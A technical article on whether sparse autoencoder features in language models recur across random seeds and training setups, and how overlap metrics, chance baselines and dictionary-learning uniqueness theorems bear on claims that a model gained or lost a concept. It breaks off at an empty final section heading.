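# How far sparse autoencoder features depend on the random seed and training choices, and what that means for claims that a concept changed

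## Sparse autoencoders and the claim that a concept changed

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds that activity as a sum of a few learned directions, picked from a long list. Many of the directions have a plain meaning. For example, one is active on Arabic text and another on adverbs of frequency. Researchers use SAEs to find out what a model represents, and sometimes what it gained or lost during training.

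That last use is difficult because two SAEs trained on the same activity of the same model, but from different random starting weights, produce lists of features that only partly agree. So a difference between two lists may come from the model or from the SAEs.

### Concepts as directions

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each layer computes a vector of numbers called activations. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a layer of 512 neurons in a small model, where each neuron outputs one of these numbers. Most neurons respond to more than one kind of thing. One neuron in this model responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

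Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, start from a different unit, the direction. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies near "queen". If concept $i$ has direction $w_i$ and is present with strength $c_i$, the activation vector is a weighted sum,

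$$x = c_1 w_1 + c_2 w_2 + c_3 w_3 + \dots$$

and nothing forces a $w_i$ to line up with a single neuron. This is a hypothesis with a good deal of evidence behind it, and some concepts may not fit it.

The literature often uses "feature" both for what the model represents and for what an SAE learns. Here, "concept" means the first and "feature" means the second. A feature may or may not capture a concept.

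### More concepts than dimensions

A space of $d$ dimensions can hold only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of almost perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with $d$. A network can therefore store far more concepts than it has neurons if it lets their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

Elhage and colleagues demonstrated superposition in a toy network trained to compress five concepts into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the concepts were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

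Superposition causes interference between concepts. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so when one concept is present at strength 1, a reading along the direction of an absent neighbour gives 0.31. A threshold can remove an error of that size. But if both neighbours of an absent concept are present, the false reading doubles to 0.62, and a threshold high enough to remove it would also remove many real signals. Superposition is useful only when concepts are rare enough that this seldom happens.

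The threshold matters too. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyzes two concepts that share a single dimension. A decoder with a ReLU (a function that replaces negative numbers with zero) recovers nearly all the variance of both as the concepts become rarer, whereas any linear decoder leaves at least half of each unexplained.

In a toy model, the experimenter knows the list of concepts because they wrote it. Nobody has such a list for a trained language model, so researchers use an SAE to estimate one from the model's activations.

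### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $z$ of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. The decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$:

$$z = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

Each row of the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ belongs to one feature. The encoder takes the dot product of that row with the centred activation vector, adds the feature's bias, and passes the result through $\sigma$, a function that sets most entries to zero. Each feature $i$ that has a nonzero activation $z_i$ adds its decoder direction $d_i$, scaled by $z_i$, to the output. If the percent-sign feature has activation 4 on some token, the decoder adds $4 d_i$ to the output for that token. The full set of features is called the dictionary.

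Training adjusts the weights to make a loss small:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term measures reconstruction error. $S(z)$ penalizes feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Training usually fixes every $d_i$ at length 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking its activations and lengthening its directions to match.

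The main variants differ in how they enforce sparsity:

- A ReLU+L1 SAE uses ReLU for $\sigma$ and penalizes the total size of the activations, $S(z) = \sum_i |z_i|$, which has the side effect of shrinking every activation towards zero.
- A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ largest activations on each token, zeroes the rest, and needs no penalty; Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, made it work at large scale.
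- A BatchTopK SAE, introduced in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), spends the same budget across a whole batch of tokens, so that a complicated token can use more features than a simple one.
- A JumpReLU SAE gives each feature its own learned threshold, below which the activation is zero; Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, train the number of active features directly instead of using their total size as a stand-in.

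Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the activations of 512 neurons, and Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4.

The SAE's loss contains only reconstruction and sparsity terms, with no term for meaning or for what the model's later layers do with the activations. The encoder also only approximates the sparsest combination of given directions that reproduces a vector. Finding that combination exactly is computationally intractable (NP-hard), whereas the encoder does one matrix multiplication and sets low values to zero. Bricken and colleagues chose this simple encoder partly because they worried that a stronger method might recover structure that the model itself cannot access.

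### Why two runs can differ

Training starts from random weights, and the seed is the number that fixes the random draws. Bricken and colleagues use a standard random initialization. Gao and colleagues also initialize the encoder as the transpose of the decoder, so that each feature starts out detecting the direction it adds. Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps from these starting weights.

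Some of the resulting variety is harmless because features have no inherent order. Swapping both the encoder rows and the decoder directions of features 12 and 907 leaves the SAE computing the same function. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) counts two dictionaries as equivalent when their directions agree up to order and scale. Anyone comparing two runs has to pair up the features before asking whether they differ.

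The same symmetry shows that the loss is not convex, meaning not shaped like a single bowl. If it were convex, the midpoint between two equally good solutions would be at least as good as either. But averaging a trained SAE with a shuffled copy of itself blends every feature with an unrelated one, and the resulting SAE reconstructs badly. A non-convex loss can have many local optima, where every small step increases the loss, and these need not be shuffled copies of one another.

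Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, attribute the disagreement between seeds to this. They add that TopK's abrupt cutoff may worsen the disagreement, and that one might still have expected different optima to share more features than they did.

The starting weights affect which features an autoencoder learns because a feature learns mainly from the tokens on which it is active. If one feature starts near the percent-sign direction, it is active on percent signs, gets better at reconstructing them, and leaves little error there for other features to reduce. Under a different seed, two features may start about equally close to that direction and end up sharing the reconstruction of percent signs. Concepts that are not single directions would make features vary more between seeds, since, as Paulo and Belrose suggest, training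 with different seeds might then produce different straight-line approximations of the same curved structure.

A seed can also determine the order in which an SAE sees its data, but most studies keep that order constant. Paulo and Belrose gave every SAE the same data in the same order, so their results isolate the effect of the starting weights. Two groups that train SAEs independently will normally use different data orders as well, so their dictionaries could well differ more than those in the study.

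Sharing a seed can mislead in the opposite direction. In 2024, Balagansky and colleagues used a public collection of SAEs to align features between adjacent layers of Google's Gemma 2 models. Paulo and Belrose later learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in the collection had started from the same seed, and they think the good alignment likely depends on the shared seed.

### The hope of a complete list

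From 2022 to 2024, many researchers hoped this work would produce a complete list of a model's features, rather than just a useful one. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wanted to "identify and enumerate over all features" of a model, here meaning its concepts. This appealed for safety reasons, because knowing every basic unit of a model's computation might make it possible to show that the model has no mechanism for, say, deliberate deception. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) called this an "ambitious dream" and offered SAEs as a step towards it.

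Bricken and colleagues conjectured that, with an unlimited dictionary size, the method would return an idealized set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries show the same set at a coarser resolution. They had some grounds for this, since a feature for base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits) appeared so reliably in their runs that they used its presence as a check for bugs. They remained agnostic about whether models really consist of such units or the units are a convenient description after the fact.

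This hope rests on the assumption that there is one correct decomposition and that training finds it. Paulo and Belrose tested that assumption by changing only the random seed. In Llama 3 8B, the largest model they tried, only 30% of features were common to two runs. They now regard a dictionary as a useful way to decompose the activations, not as a list of the features the model itself uses. Song and colleagues think this is too pessimistic and argue that better training choices can make dictionaries consistent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey of the field, lists instability across seeds as a separate failure mode of SAEs.

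### A missing percent sign

Developers often save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. Suppose a researcher trains one SAE on checkpoint 1 and another on checkpoint 2, and finds a feature for percent signs in the first SAE's dictionary but nothing like it in the second's. The researcher then has to determine whether the model lost the concept.

Researchers do use SAEs to study development over training. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), for instance, applied TopK SAEs to trace a model's internal representations. (Crosscoders, which are SAEs trained jointly on several checkpoints or models, are an attempt to avoid comparing separate runs.)

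Paulo and Belrose report a real case of the percent-sign feature, found in two SAEs trained with different seeds on the same layer of one small model, Pythia 160M. A language model wrote a description of each feature, and the two descriptions mean essentially the same thing. With either description, a language model could tell which passages activate the feature at least about 95% of the time. But the two features had a cosine similarity of only 0.75, which corresponds to an angle of 41 degrees. Many studies declare a match at 0.7. Paulo and Belrose chose the pair to illustrate its band of similarity, so it is little evidence about the typical feature. Still, a different seed could have given a similarity just below 0.7, and "percent sign" would then have been listed as a concept that vanished even though the model had not changed.

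There are three rival explanations for the gap in the second dictionary.

The model may have stopped representing percent signs separately between the checkpoints, in which case SAEs trained on checkpoint 2 would lack the feature regardless of seed. In a milder change, the model would still represent percent signs but along a new direction. Comparing decoder directions would show a loss in that case too, even though the concept survived.

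Alternatively, the second run may have divided the same content differently. Instead of one percent-sign feature, it might have one for percentages in financial news and another for percentages in opinion polls, or a single broad feature for any symbol that follows a number. Bricken and colleagues saw this kind of division when they enlarged a dictionary from 512 to 4,096 features. The single base64 feature became three, one for letters, one for digits, and one for strings that encode ordinary text. When they compared SAEs from two separately trained models, they noted that weakly matched features could reflect either different divisions or real differences between the models. They could not tell which from the comparison, because both the model and the SAE had changed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) ask a similar question about individual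 features, namely whether the direction is absent from the new dictionary or the SAE picked a different set of directions for the same region of activation space.

The SAEs may also have been trained on different data or with different settings. An SAE learns only from the activations that some body of text produces in the model, so its dictionary reflects both the text and the model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two concepts always occur together in that text, no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate them. For example, if every percent sign in the text appears inside a financial table, the SAE might never learn to separate the sign from the table. Dictionary size and sparsity settings can also determine whether the dictionary includes a narrow feature.

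A control experiment by Bricken and colleagues gives particular reason to doubt this explanation for the percent sign. They shuffled the entries of their model's weight matrices, which destroys what the model had learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. The SAE still produced many features that respond to a single token, such as "file" or a full stop. A feature for "%" could be of the same kind, in which case even its presence at checkpoint 1 was weak evidence that the model had learned anything about percentages.

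The missing feature is stronger evidence that the model lost the concept if the feature usually reappears when only the seed changes. Let $p$ be its reappearance probability, the chance that it appears in a new dictionary trained on the same model with a different seed. The feature is absent with probability $1-p$ if the model did not change, and almost certainly absent if the model lost the concept. Its absence therefore multiplies the odds of a real loss by roughly $1/(1-p)$.

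Suppose the researcher gave a real loss a 10% chance beforehand. The absence of a feature with $p = 0.99$ raises that to about 92%, while the absence of a feature drawn at random from a dictionary with 30% overlap between seeds raises it to only about 14%. The calculation assumes that both SAEs had the same kind of data and the same settings, since $p$ may differ if either changes.

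## How the overlap between two dictionaries is measured

The reappearance probability depends on what counts as the same feature. The two percent-sign features had a cosine similarity of 0.75, so they match at a cutoff of 0.7 but not at 0.8. Studies also differ in how they pair features, and in whether they then count the matches above a cutoff or average the cosine similarities.

### Pairing the features

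Nearly every measure starts from one table. Take dictionaries $A$ and $B$, scale every decoder direction to length 1, and compute the cosine of each direction in $A$ with each direction in $B$:

$$C_{ij} = d_i^{A} \cdot d_j^{B}$$

The simplest rule, nearest match, pairs each feature in $A$ with the feature in $B$ that has the highest cosine with it, so several features in $A$ can share a partner. One-to-one matching gives every feature its own partner, using the pairing with the largest sum of cosines. The Hungarian algorithm can find this pairing without trying every one.

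The two rules give different answers for these invented cosines:

| | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | $b_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| $a_2$ | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| $a_3$ | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

Under nearest match, $a_1$ and $a_2$ both go to $b_1$, and $a_3$ goes to $b_3$. All three cosines are above 0.7, so the overlap is 100%. Under one-to-one matching, only one of $a_1$ and $a_2$ can be paired with $b_1$. Pairing $a_1$ with $b_1$ gives a total cosine of 0.90 + 0.20 + 0.95 = 2.05, while pairing $a_2$ with $b_1$ gives 0.40 + 0.80 + 0.95 = 2.15. The second total is larger, so $a_1$ is paired with $b_2$ at a cosine of 0.40. The overlap drops to two thirds because $a_1$ now counts as unmatched, even though its closest counterpart in $B$ has a cosine of 0.90, compared with 0.80 for $a_2$.

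Nearest match also depends on which dictionary the search starts from. Starting from $B$, the best cosine for $b_2$ is only 0.40, so the overlap is two thirds instead of 100%. If $A$ came from an earlier checkpoint, nearest match would show one feature gained and none lost, whereas one-to-one matching would show one gained and one lost.

On real dictionaries the two rules rarely disagree. Gerasimov and colleagues use nearest match because it needs much less computation and works one feature at a time. When they repeated the analysis with the Hungarian algorithm, the overlap between the two sets of matched features was 0.978, meaning that both rules matched about 98% of the features that either matched. Paulo and Belrose also found almost the same fraction of shared features with both rules, since the Hungarian algorithm paired most features with their nearest neighbours. The rules differ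 more in computing time. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) needed a few hours on a multi-core processor for one Hungarian comparison of dictionaries with 65,536 features.

### Requiring the encoders to agree

Two features can have similar decoder directions but different encoder rows, so Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm once on the decoder directions and once on the encoder rows. They count a feature as shared only if both runs match it to the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. In Pythia 160M, the average cosine was 0.72 for features with the same partner in both runs and 0.33 for features with different partners.

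This stricter rule can greatly lower the measured overlap. In *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) trained SAEs with three seeds on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. With a common training setup, 48% of features had a nearest match above 0.7, but only 1.7% passed the rule of Paulo and Belrose. The gap could arise because the encoders disagree or because many features share one nearest match. A reader who sees 48% overlap in one study and 2% in another therefore can't conclude from those figures alone that the SAEs behaved differently.

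When the encoder and decoder matchings give a feature the same partner, that is weak evidence that the two features are the same unless their cosines also pass a cutoff. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared a BatchTopK SAE trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. The two matchings gave the same partner for 66.6% of features, but only 2.2% also had both cosines above 0.7. The mean decoder cosine was 0.454.

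One of the three example pairs, from ReLU SAEs on the same model, matches a feature for the word "average" with a feature for mathematical formatting and LaTeX code. Both features have index 2782 in their dictionaries, and the features in another of the pairs also share an index. That would almost never happen if the SAEs had independent starting weights, so the runs probably started from the same weights. If they did, some of the 66.6% overlap may come from the shared initialization.

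### Averaging the cosines

Mean maximum cosine takes each feature's highest cosine similarity with any feature in the other dictionary and averages these values. In the table above, it is 0.88 starting from $A$ and 0.75 starting from $B$. It has the same weakness as nearest match, because one feature in $B$ can raise the scores of many features in $A$.

Song and colleagues average over a one-to-one matching instead. Their measure is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient (PW-MCC). For two dictionaries of $F$ features with directions of length 1,

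$$\text{PW-MCC}(A,B) = \frac{1}{F}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{F} \left| d_i^{A} \cdot d_{\pi(i)}^{B} \right|$$

where $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. The table gives 2.15 / 3, or 0.72.

Taking the absolute value counts a direction and its exact opposite as the same feature. This suits methods whose coefficients can be negative, but SAE feature activations are never negative, so a feature that adds $d$ can't replace one that adds $-d$. In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, opposite directions represented different concepts.

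Different distributions of cosines can also have the same average. Song and colleagues report a PW-MCC of about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations. If every pair had a cosine of 0.80, the overlap at a cutoff of 0.7 would be 100%. If three quarters of the pairs had a cosine of 0.98 and the rest had 0.26, the average would still be 0.80, but the overlap would be 75%. In the first case, every feature recurs with a somewhat different direction, while in the second, a quarter of the features have no close counterpart. Paulo and Belrose found that the cosines formed two clusters, one of close counterparts and one of largely unrelated pairs, which looks more like the second case.

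Two dictionaries can have a low average even when both recover the underlying concepts well. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 features for 80 known synthetic concepts, the SAEs scored 0.95 on recovering the concepts, but their PW-MCC was only 0.77. Several features could fit one concept, and different runs learned different ones.

### Following one feature across many seeds

An overlap of 50% could mean that half the features always recur, or that every feature recurs half the time. To tell these apart, Gerasimov and colleagues train $N+1$ SAEs that differ only in their seed, take one as the anchor, and count how many of the other $N$ dictionaries contain a match for each of its features. The estimated reappearance probability of feature $i$ is

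$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left\{ \max_j \; d_i^{(0)} \cdot d_j^{(k)} \ge \theta \right\}$$

The bracket equals 1 if the nearest match in dictionary $k$ reaches the cutoff $\theta$, and 0 otherwise. The cutoff is 0.7, following earlier work. The mean of $\hat{p}_i$ over all features is the average overlap under nearest match.

They call a feature stable if $\hat{p}_i$ is at least 0.95 and unstable if it is at most 0.05. Their main experiment had 95 comparison dictionaries, so a stable feature had a match in at least 91 of them and an unstable one in at most 4. Estimates from fewer dictionaries are less precise. With eight, a feature whose true probability is 0.9 has a 43% chance of appearing in all of them, so it can be hard to distinguish from a feature at 0.99. The difference matters for claims of loss, because a missing feature multiplies the odds of a real loss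 by about 10 if its true probability is 0.9 and by about 100 if it is 0.99.

The cutoff is a convention. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised it, the stable fraction fell and the unstable fraction rose for every type of SAE, but the types stayed in the same order. A ranking of SAE types can therefore stay the same when the cutoff changes, but a figure for how often a feature reappears means little without the cutoff used.

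### The score that chance would give

Even unrelated dictionaries score above zero on the averages. The cosine of two random directions in $d$ dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{d}$. Its typical size is small: Jedryszek and Crook give a mean absolute value of 0.035 for $d = 512$. But a nearest match is the largest of $F$ such cosines, and that is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \ln F}{d}}$$

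For $F = 16{,}384$ and $d = 768$, this is $\sqrt{19.4/768}$, or 0.16, which is slightly higher than the true average of about 0.14. A cosine of 0.7 would be 19 standard deviations from zero, so two random dictionaries of this size would have essentially no overlap at that cutoff.

The chance level is higher in smaller spaces. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports a mean maximum cosine of 0.73 for a small transformer with $d = 128$, 2.44 times the random level, which puts chance at 0.30. One synthetic test by Song and colleagues uses 16 features in 8 dimensions. With random directions, the best absolute cosine there would average about 0.68, and 44% of features would reach 0.7.

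Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee an overlap score above chance. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* describes SAEs trained with limited compute whose reconstruction looked converged while their decoder similarity was within 1.5% of the random level. The training procedure can also raise the score. Liu found that restarting dead features pushed the mean maximum cosine up to 0.888 early in training, but it later fell below the level of an SAE trained without restarts.

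The formula assumes that directions spread evenly over all $d$ dimensions, but there is no reason to expect this of SAE features. Activations vary much more along some directions than others, and an SAE lowers its loss mostly by covering the directions with high variance. The features of two SAEs could therefore lie in the same region without any closer match between them. If 16,384 random directions all lay within 100 of the 768 dimensions, the chance level would be roughly 0.4. An observed mean of 0.4 would then be no better than chance, even though it is well above the formula's value for 768 dimensions.

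A control SAE can account for the uneven spread of variance across activation directions. In a study of vision encoders, *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) trained control SAEs on random Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real activations. These vectors keep the high-variance directions and lose all other structure. In two settings with 2,560 matched pairs each, only one pair of features, one from a real SAE and one from a control, had nearly the same effect when removed.

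Gerasimov and colleagues used a different control, a GPT-2 with random weights. Over a wide range of cutoffs, few features of SAEs trained on it were stable, although many still had convincing descriptions. A percent-sign feature that recurs under nearly every seed is therefore less likely to reflect only the text and nothing that the model learned, though it would be better to check whether the same feature also recurs in SAEs trained on the random model.

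### Split features and mismatched activations

Suppose $A$ has one percent-sign feature and $B$ has two perpendicular ones, one for financial news and one for opinion polls, whose directions add up to the original. The original has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.707, with each of them. That barely counts as a match, and one-to-one matching can pair the original with only one of them. With an equal three-way split, the cosine falls to $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.577, and the original counts as missing even though $B$ covers its direction completely. Real split features may point partly the same way, which would raise these cosines. Li tried to catch splits by combining several features of the second SAE, but even a weighted sum of all of them seldom reproduced the effect of removing a poorly matched feature.

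Two features can also have the same direction and be active on different tokens. Li measures how far a match's contribution is from the original feature's, as a fraction of the original's squared size:

$$\text{error} = 1 + r^2 - 2\,r\,c\,\rho$$

Here $c$ is the decoder cosine, $\rho$ is the cosine of the two features' activations across all tokens, and $r$ is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. Identical contributions give an error of 0, and having no match gives 1. If two features have the same direction and the same overall size but $\rho$ is only 0.5, the error is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, the same as with no match. As an extreme case, Li copied SAEs and shuffled the encoder rows among the features without changing the decoder directions. Every pair had a decoder cosine of 1, but none of the 640 pairs passed the removal test.

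Some researchers therefore match features by their activations. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) records each feature's average activation on 50,000 images and pairs the features with the most similar records. This ranked training methods in the same order as decoder cosines did, but the two approaches may have paired different features. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) compares whole distributions of activations, using a distance based on how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous 2026 benchmark, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, which compares cosine and optimal-transport matching by the effects of removing matched features or substituting one for another.

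Li's formula also shows that a cutoff of 0.7 is loose. For given $c$ and $\rho$, the error is smallest when $r = c\rho$, and that minimum is $1 - (c\rho)^2$. A pair with a decoder cosine of 0.7 therefore has an error of at least 0.51, even if the two features are active in perfect proportion on every token. Li accepts an error of at most 0.25, which requires a decoder cosine of at least 0.87. The percent-sign pair has a decoder cosine of 0.75, so its error is at least 0.44. Although its two features have nearly the same description, replacing either with the other would change the activations substantially.

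## When sparse data determine a single dictionary, in theory

Research on sparse coding, most of it older than SAEs, gives conditions under which only one dictionary can fit a set of data. If SAEs met those conditions, every seed would give the same features up to order and scale. A missing feature would then be evidence that the model or the data had changed.

### The spark condition

Suppose that every activation vector is $x = Dz$, ignoring the bias, where the columns $d_1, \dots, d_F$ of the matrix $D$ are the decoder directions and the code $z$ has at most $k$ nonzero entries. Even if $D$ is known, it may not be possible to recover $z$ from $x$. For example, if $d_1 + d_2 = d_3 + d_4$, then features 1 and 2, each with value 1, produce the same vector as features 3 and 4 with those values, so we can't tell from the vector which pair was active.

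The spark condition excludes such cases. For any two codes $z$ and $z'$ with at most $k$ nonzero entries each,

$$Dz = Dz' \;\Longrightarrow\; z = z'$$

The textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) defines the spark of a matrix as the smallest number of columns that are linearly dependent, meaning at least one is a weighted sum of the others. The condition holds exactly when $\text{spark}(D) > 2k$, that is, when any $2k$ directions are independent. The factor of two arises because two codes with $k$ nonzero entries each can differ in up to $2k$ entries. In the example above, four directions are dependent, so the condition fails for $k = 2$.

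A space of $d$ dimensions holds at most $d$ independent directions, so the condition requires $2k \le d$. An SAE with $k = 64$ on 768-dimensional activations is well within that limit. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, showed that almost every matrix with at least $2k$ rows meets the condition, so randomly drawn directions meet it with probability one. But a trained model's directions are not random, and checking the condition for a given dictionary is NP-hard.

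### The uniqueness theorem

An SAE has to learn $D$ as well as the codes. Song and colleagues base their case for consistent features on a theorem that Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* For any $F$ and $k$, there is a set of

$$N = k\binom{F}{k}^2$$

codes, each with at most $k$ nonzero entries, that works for every dictionary $D$ satisfying the spark condition. If another dictionary $D'$ with $F$ directions reproduces all $N$ vectors exactly, also with at most $k$ nonzero entries per code, then $D'$ has the same directions as $D$ up to order and scale. The version in Song and colleagues assumes the spark condition for both dictionaries, but the original needs it only for $D$.

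The proof starts by counting samples. With $F = 16$ and $k = 3$, there are 560 ways to choose three directions, and the construction places 3 × 560 = 1,680 samples in the subspace of each triple. $D'$ also has only 560 triples, so at least three of those 1,680 samples must use the same triple of $D'$. Three independent samples fix a three-dimensional subspace, so the two triples span the same subspace. The proof then intersects subspaces to identify single directions. The subspace of $d_1, d_2, d_3$ and the subspace of $d_1, d_2, d_4$ share only the plane of $d_1$ and $d_2$, and that plane meets the plane of $d_1$ and $d_3$ only along $d_1$.

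The full set for this small case has 940,800 samples. Hillar and Sommer also show that far fewer samples suffice if the codes are random and the dictionary is fixed beforehand. Garfinkle and Hillar lowered the number of samples needed for codes that work with every dictionary. The last column uses the dictionary size and $k$ from Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment.

| Result | Samples that suffice | $F=16$, $k=3$ | $F=16{,}384$, $k=64$ |
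|---|---|---|---|
| Hillar and Sommer, any dictionary | $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ | 940,800 | about $10^{363}$ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, any dictionary | $F(k-1)\binom{F}{k}+F$ | 17,936 | about $10^{187}$ |
| Hillar and Sommer, random codes for a fixed dictionary | $(k+1)\binom{F}{k}$ | 2,240 | about $10^{182}$ |

Song and colleagues ran a synthetic test at the smaller size with 50,000 random samples, or about 89 per triple, though four per triple would be enough. At the larger size, no data set comes close to the number of samples needed, since SAEs usually train on hundreds of millions or billions of tokens.

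These counts are sufficient, but nobody has shown that they are necessary. Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments succeed with less data than their bounds require. In simulations by Garfinkle and Hillar, the chance of success approached one at a small fraction of their own count. A real dataset that falls short of these counts may therefore still determine a single dictionary, though the theorem can't guarantee it.

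The data also need not contain every combination of concepts. If 16 concepts are arranged in a four-by-four grid, Garfinkle and Hillar prove that data containing only the four rows and four columns as groups are enough, given enough samples of each group. Each concept is the only one that its row and column share, so intersecting the subspaces spanned by those two groups isolates its direction. Concepts that always occur together cannot be separated this way, because every group that contains one also contains the other.

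The theorem also covers imperfect reconstruction and dictionaries that are too large. When reconstruction has a small error $\varepsilon$, the recovered directions are off by at most a constant times $\varepsilon$, but there is no efficient general way to compute the constant. When the dictionary is too large, the guarantee covers fewer directions. With 18 features for the 16 concepts in the grid, it covers 14, and with twice as many features as concepts, it covers none for any $k$ above 1. Nobody knows how many concepts a language model has, so we can't tell how far a real dictionary is from the right size.

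### The argument for TopK SAEs

Song and colleagues argue that an ideal TopK SAE would satisfy the theorem. Such an SAE has at most $k$ active features by construction, and training pushes its reconstruction error towards zero. The spark condition follows from what they call the round-trip property, which means that decoding any code with at most $k$ nonzero entries and then encoding the result returns the original code. If this property holds, no two such codes can decode to the same vector, because the encoder gives only one output for each input.

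The round-trip property follows from assuming that the SAE has zero error on the training data and that every code with at most $k$ nonzero entries is the encoder's output for some training vector. No finite data set can satisfy the second assumption, because the entries are real numbers and there are infinitely many such codes. Song and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can verify this assumption on finite data and suggest diverse training data as an approximation. The argument gives a reason to expect more agreement from a TopK SAE that reconstructs well on varied data, but no estimate of how much more.

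### Training on less data

Ghosh and colleagues prove a theorem about a different comparison. One SAE trains on $N$ activation vectors and another on a random fraction $q$ of them. As $N$ grows with $q$ fixed, the two sets of decoder directions converge up to order, and so do the two sets of encoder rows. The theorem has four assumptions:

- Both runs have the same objective, with the same architecture, preprocessing, sparsity mechanism and weighting of the data.
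- For both runs, the average loss on the sample converges to the expected loss on the whole distribution, uniformly over all settings of the SAE's weights.
- Training approaches the lowest possible loss on its sample as the data grow.
- All SAEs with the lowest expected loss have the same features up to order, and SAEs with clearly different features have a clearly higher loss.

In the proof, the first two assumptions give both runs the same target, the third brings both close to an optimum, and the fourth makes every optimum the same dictionary. This last assumption, identifiability, is the property in question when seeds are compared. The theorem therefore shows that using less data does no lasting harm if there is only one best dictionary, but it is not evidence that there is only one. It also gives no rate of convergence, so it can't be used to tell whether 5 million tokens are enough.

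Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with different seeds on the same data, so the SAEs minimized the same loss. If they had all reached the lowest possible loss, and only one dictionary attained it, they would have learned the same features. In Llama 3 8B they shared only 30% of their features, so either training stopped short of the lowest loss, or more than one dictionary attains it, or both.

### Three directions in one plane

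When three or more feature directions lie in one plane, the data determine the plane but may not determine the directions, so the optimum may not be unique. Any two of the directions that aren't on the same line span the plane, so any three are linearly dependent and the spark condition fails for $k = 2$.

SAE activations can't be negative, but this does not remove the problem. Let dictionary $A$ have unit directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and dictionary $B$ at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every point in the plane lies between two neighbouring directions in each dictionary, so either dictionary can reconstruct it exactly with at most two active features. If the data are spread evenly around the plane, the dictionaries also have the same average L1 penalty, because $B$ is a rotated copy of $A$. Yet each direction in $A$ is 60 degrees from its nearest neighbours in $B$, a cosine of 0.5, so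 the overlap at a cutoff of 0.7 is zero.

Suppose someone trained these two SAEs on two checkpoints of a model that had not changed. Comparing the features one by one would show three concepts lost and three gained, while comparing the planes would show no difference. The ambiguity can also hide a real change. If the model rotated its concepts within the plane and the activations stayed evenly spread, no dictionary trained on them could reveal the rotation.

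A high overlap doesn't rule out this ambiguity. If each seed rotated the three directions by a random angle, all three would match at a cutoff of 0.7 in 76% of comparisons, because directions within 45.6 degrees of each other count as a match. Arbitrary directions match much less often in a subspace with more dimensions.

Uneven data can favour one dictionary over another. If each concept often occurs alone, many points lie exactly on its line. A dictionary with that direction needs one feature to represent those points instead of two, so a sparsity penalty favours it. But a TopK SAE that can use two features for each point in the plane has zero error with or without that direction. Which concepts occur together also matters. Garfinkle and Hillar construct six directions, one of them the sum of three others, that violate the spark condition for $k = 2$ and still have a unique dictionary,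 because the pairs that would make it ambiguous never occur in the data.

Gerasimov and colleagues found something like the plane in GPT-2. The subspace that the unstable features span recurs across seeds, and a simulation with low-rank concepts reproduces the pattern. They conclude that SAEs often learn different directions within a shared region. But that subspace has hundreds of dimensions, so it constrains any single feature far less than a plane would.

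### Concepts on curves and surfaces

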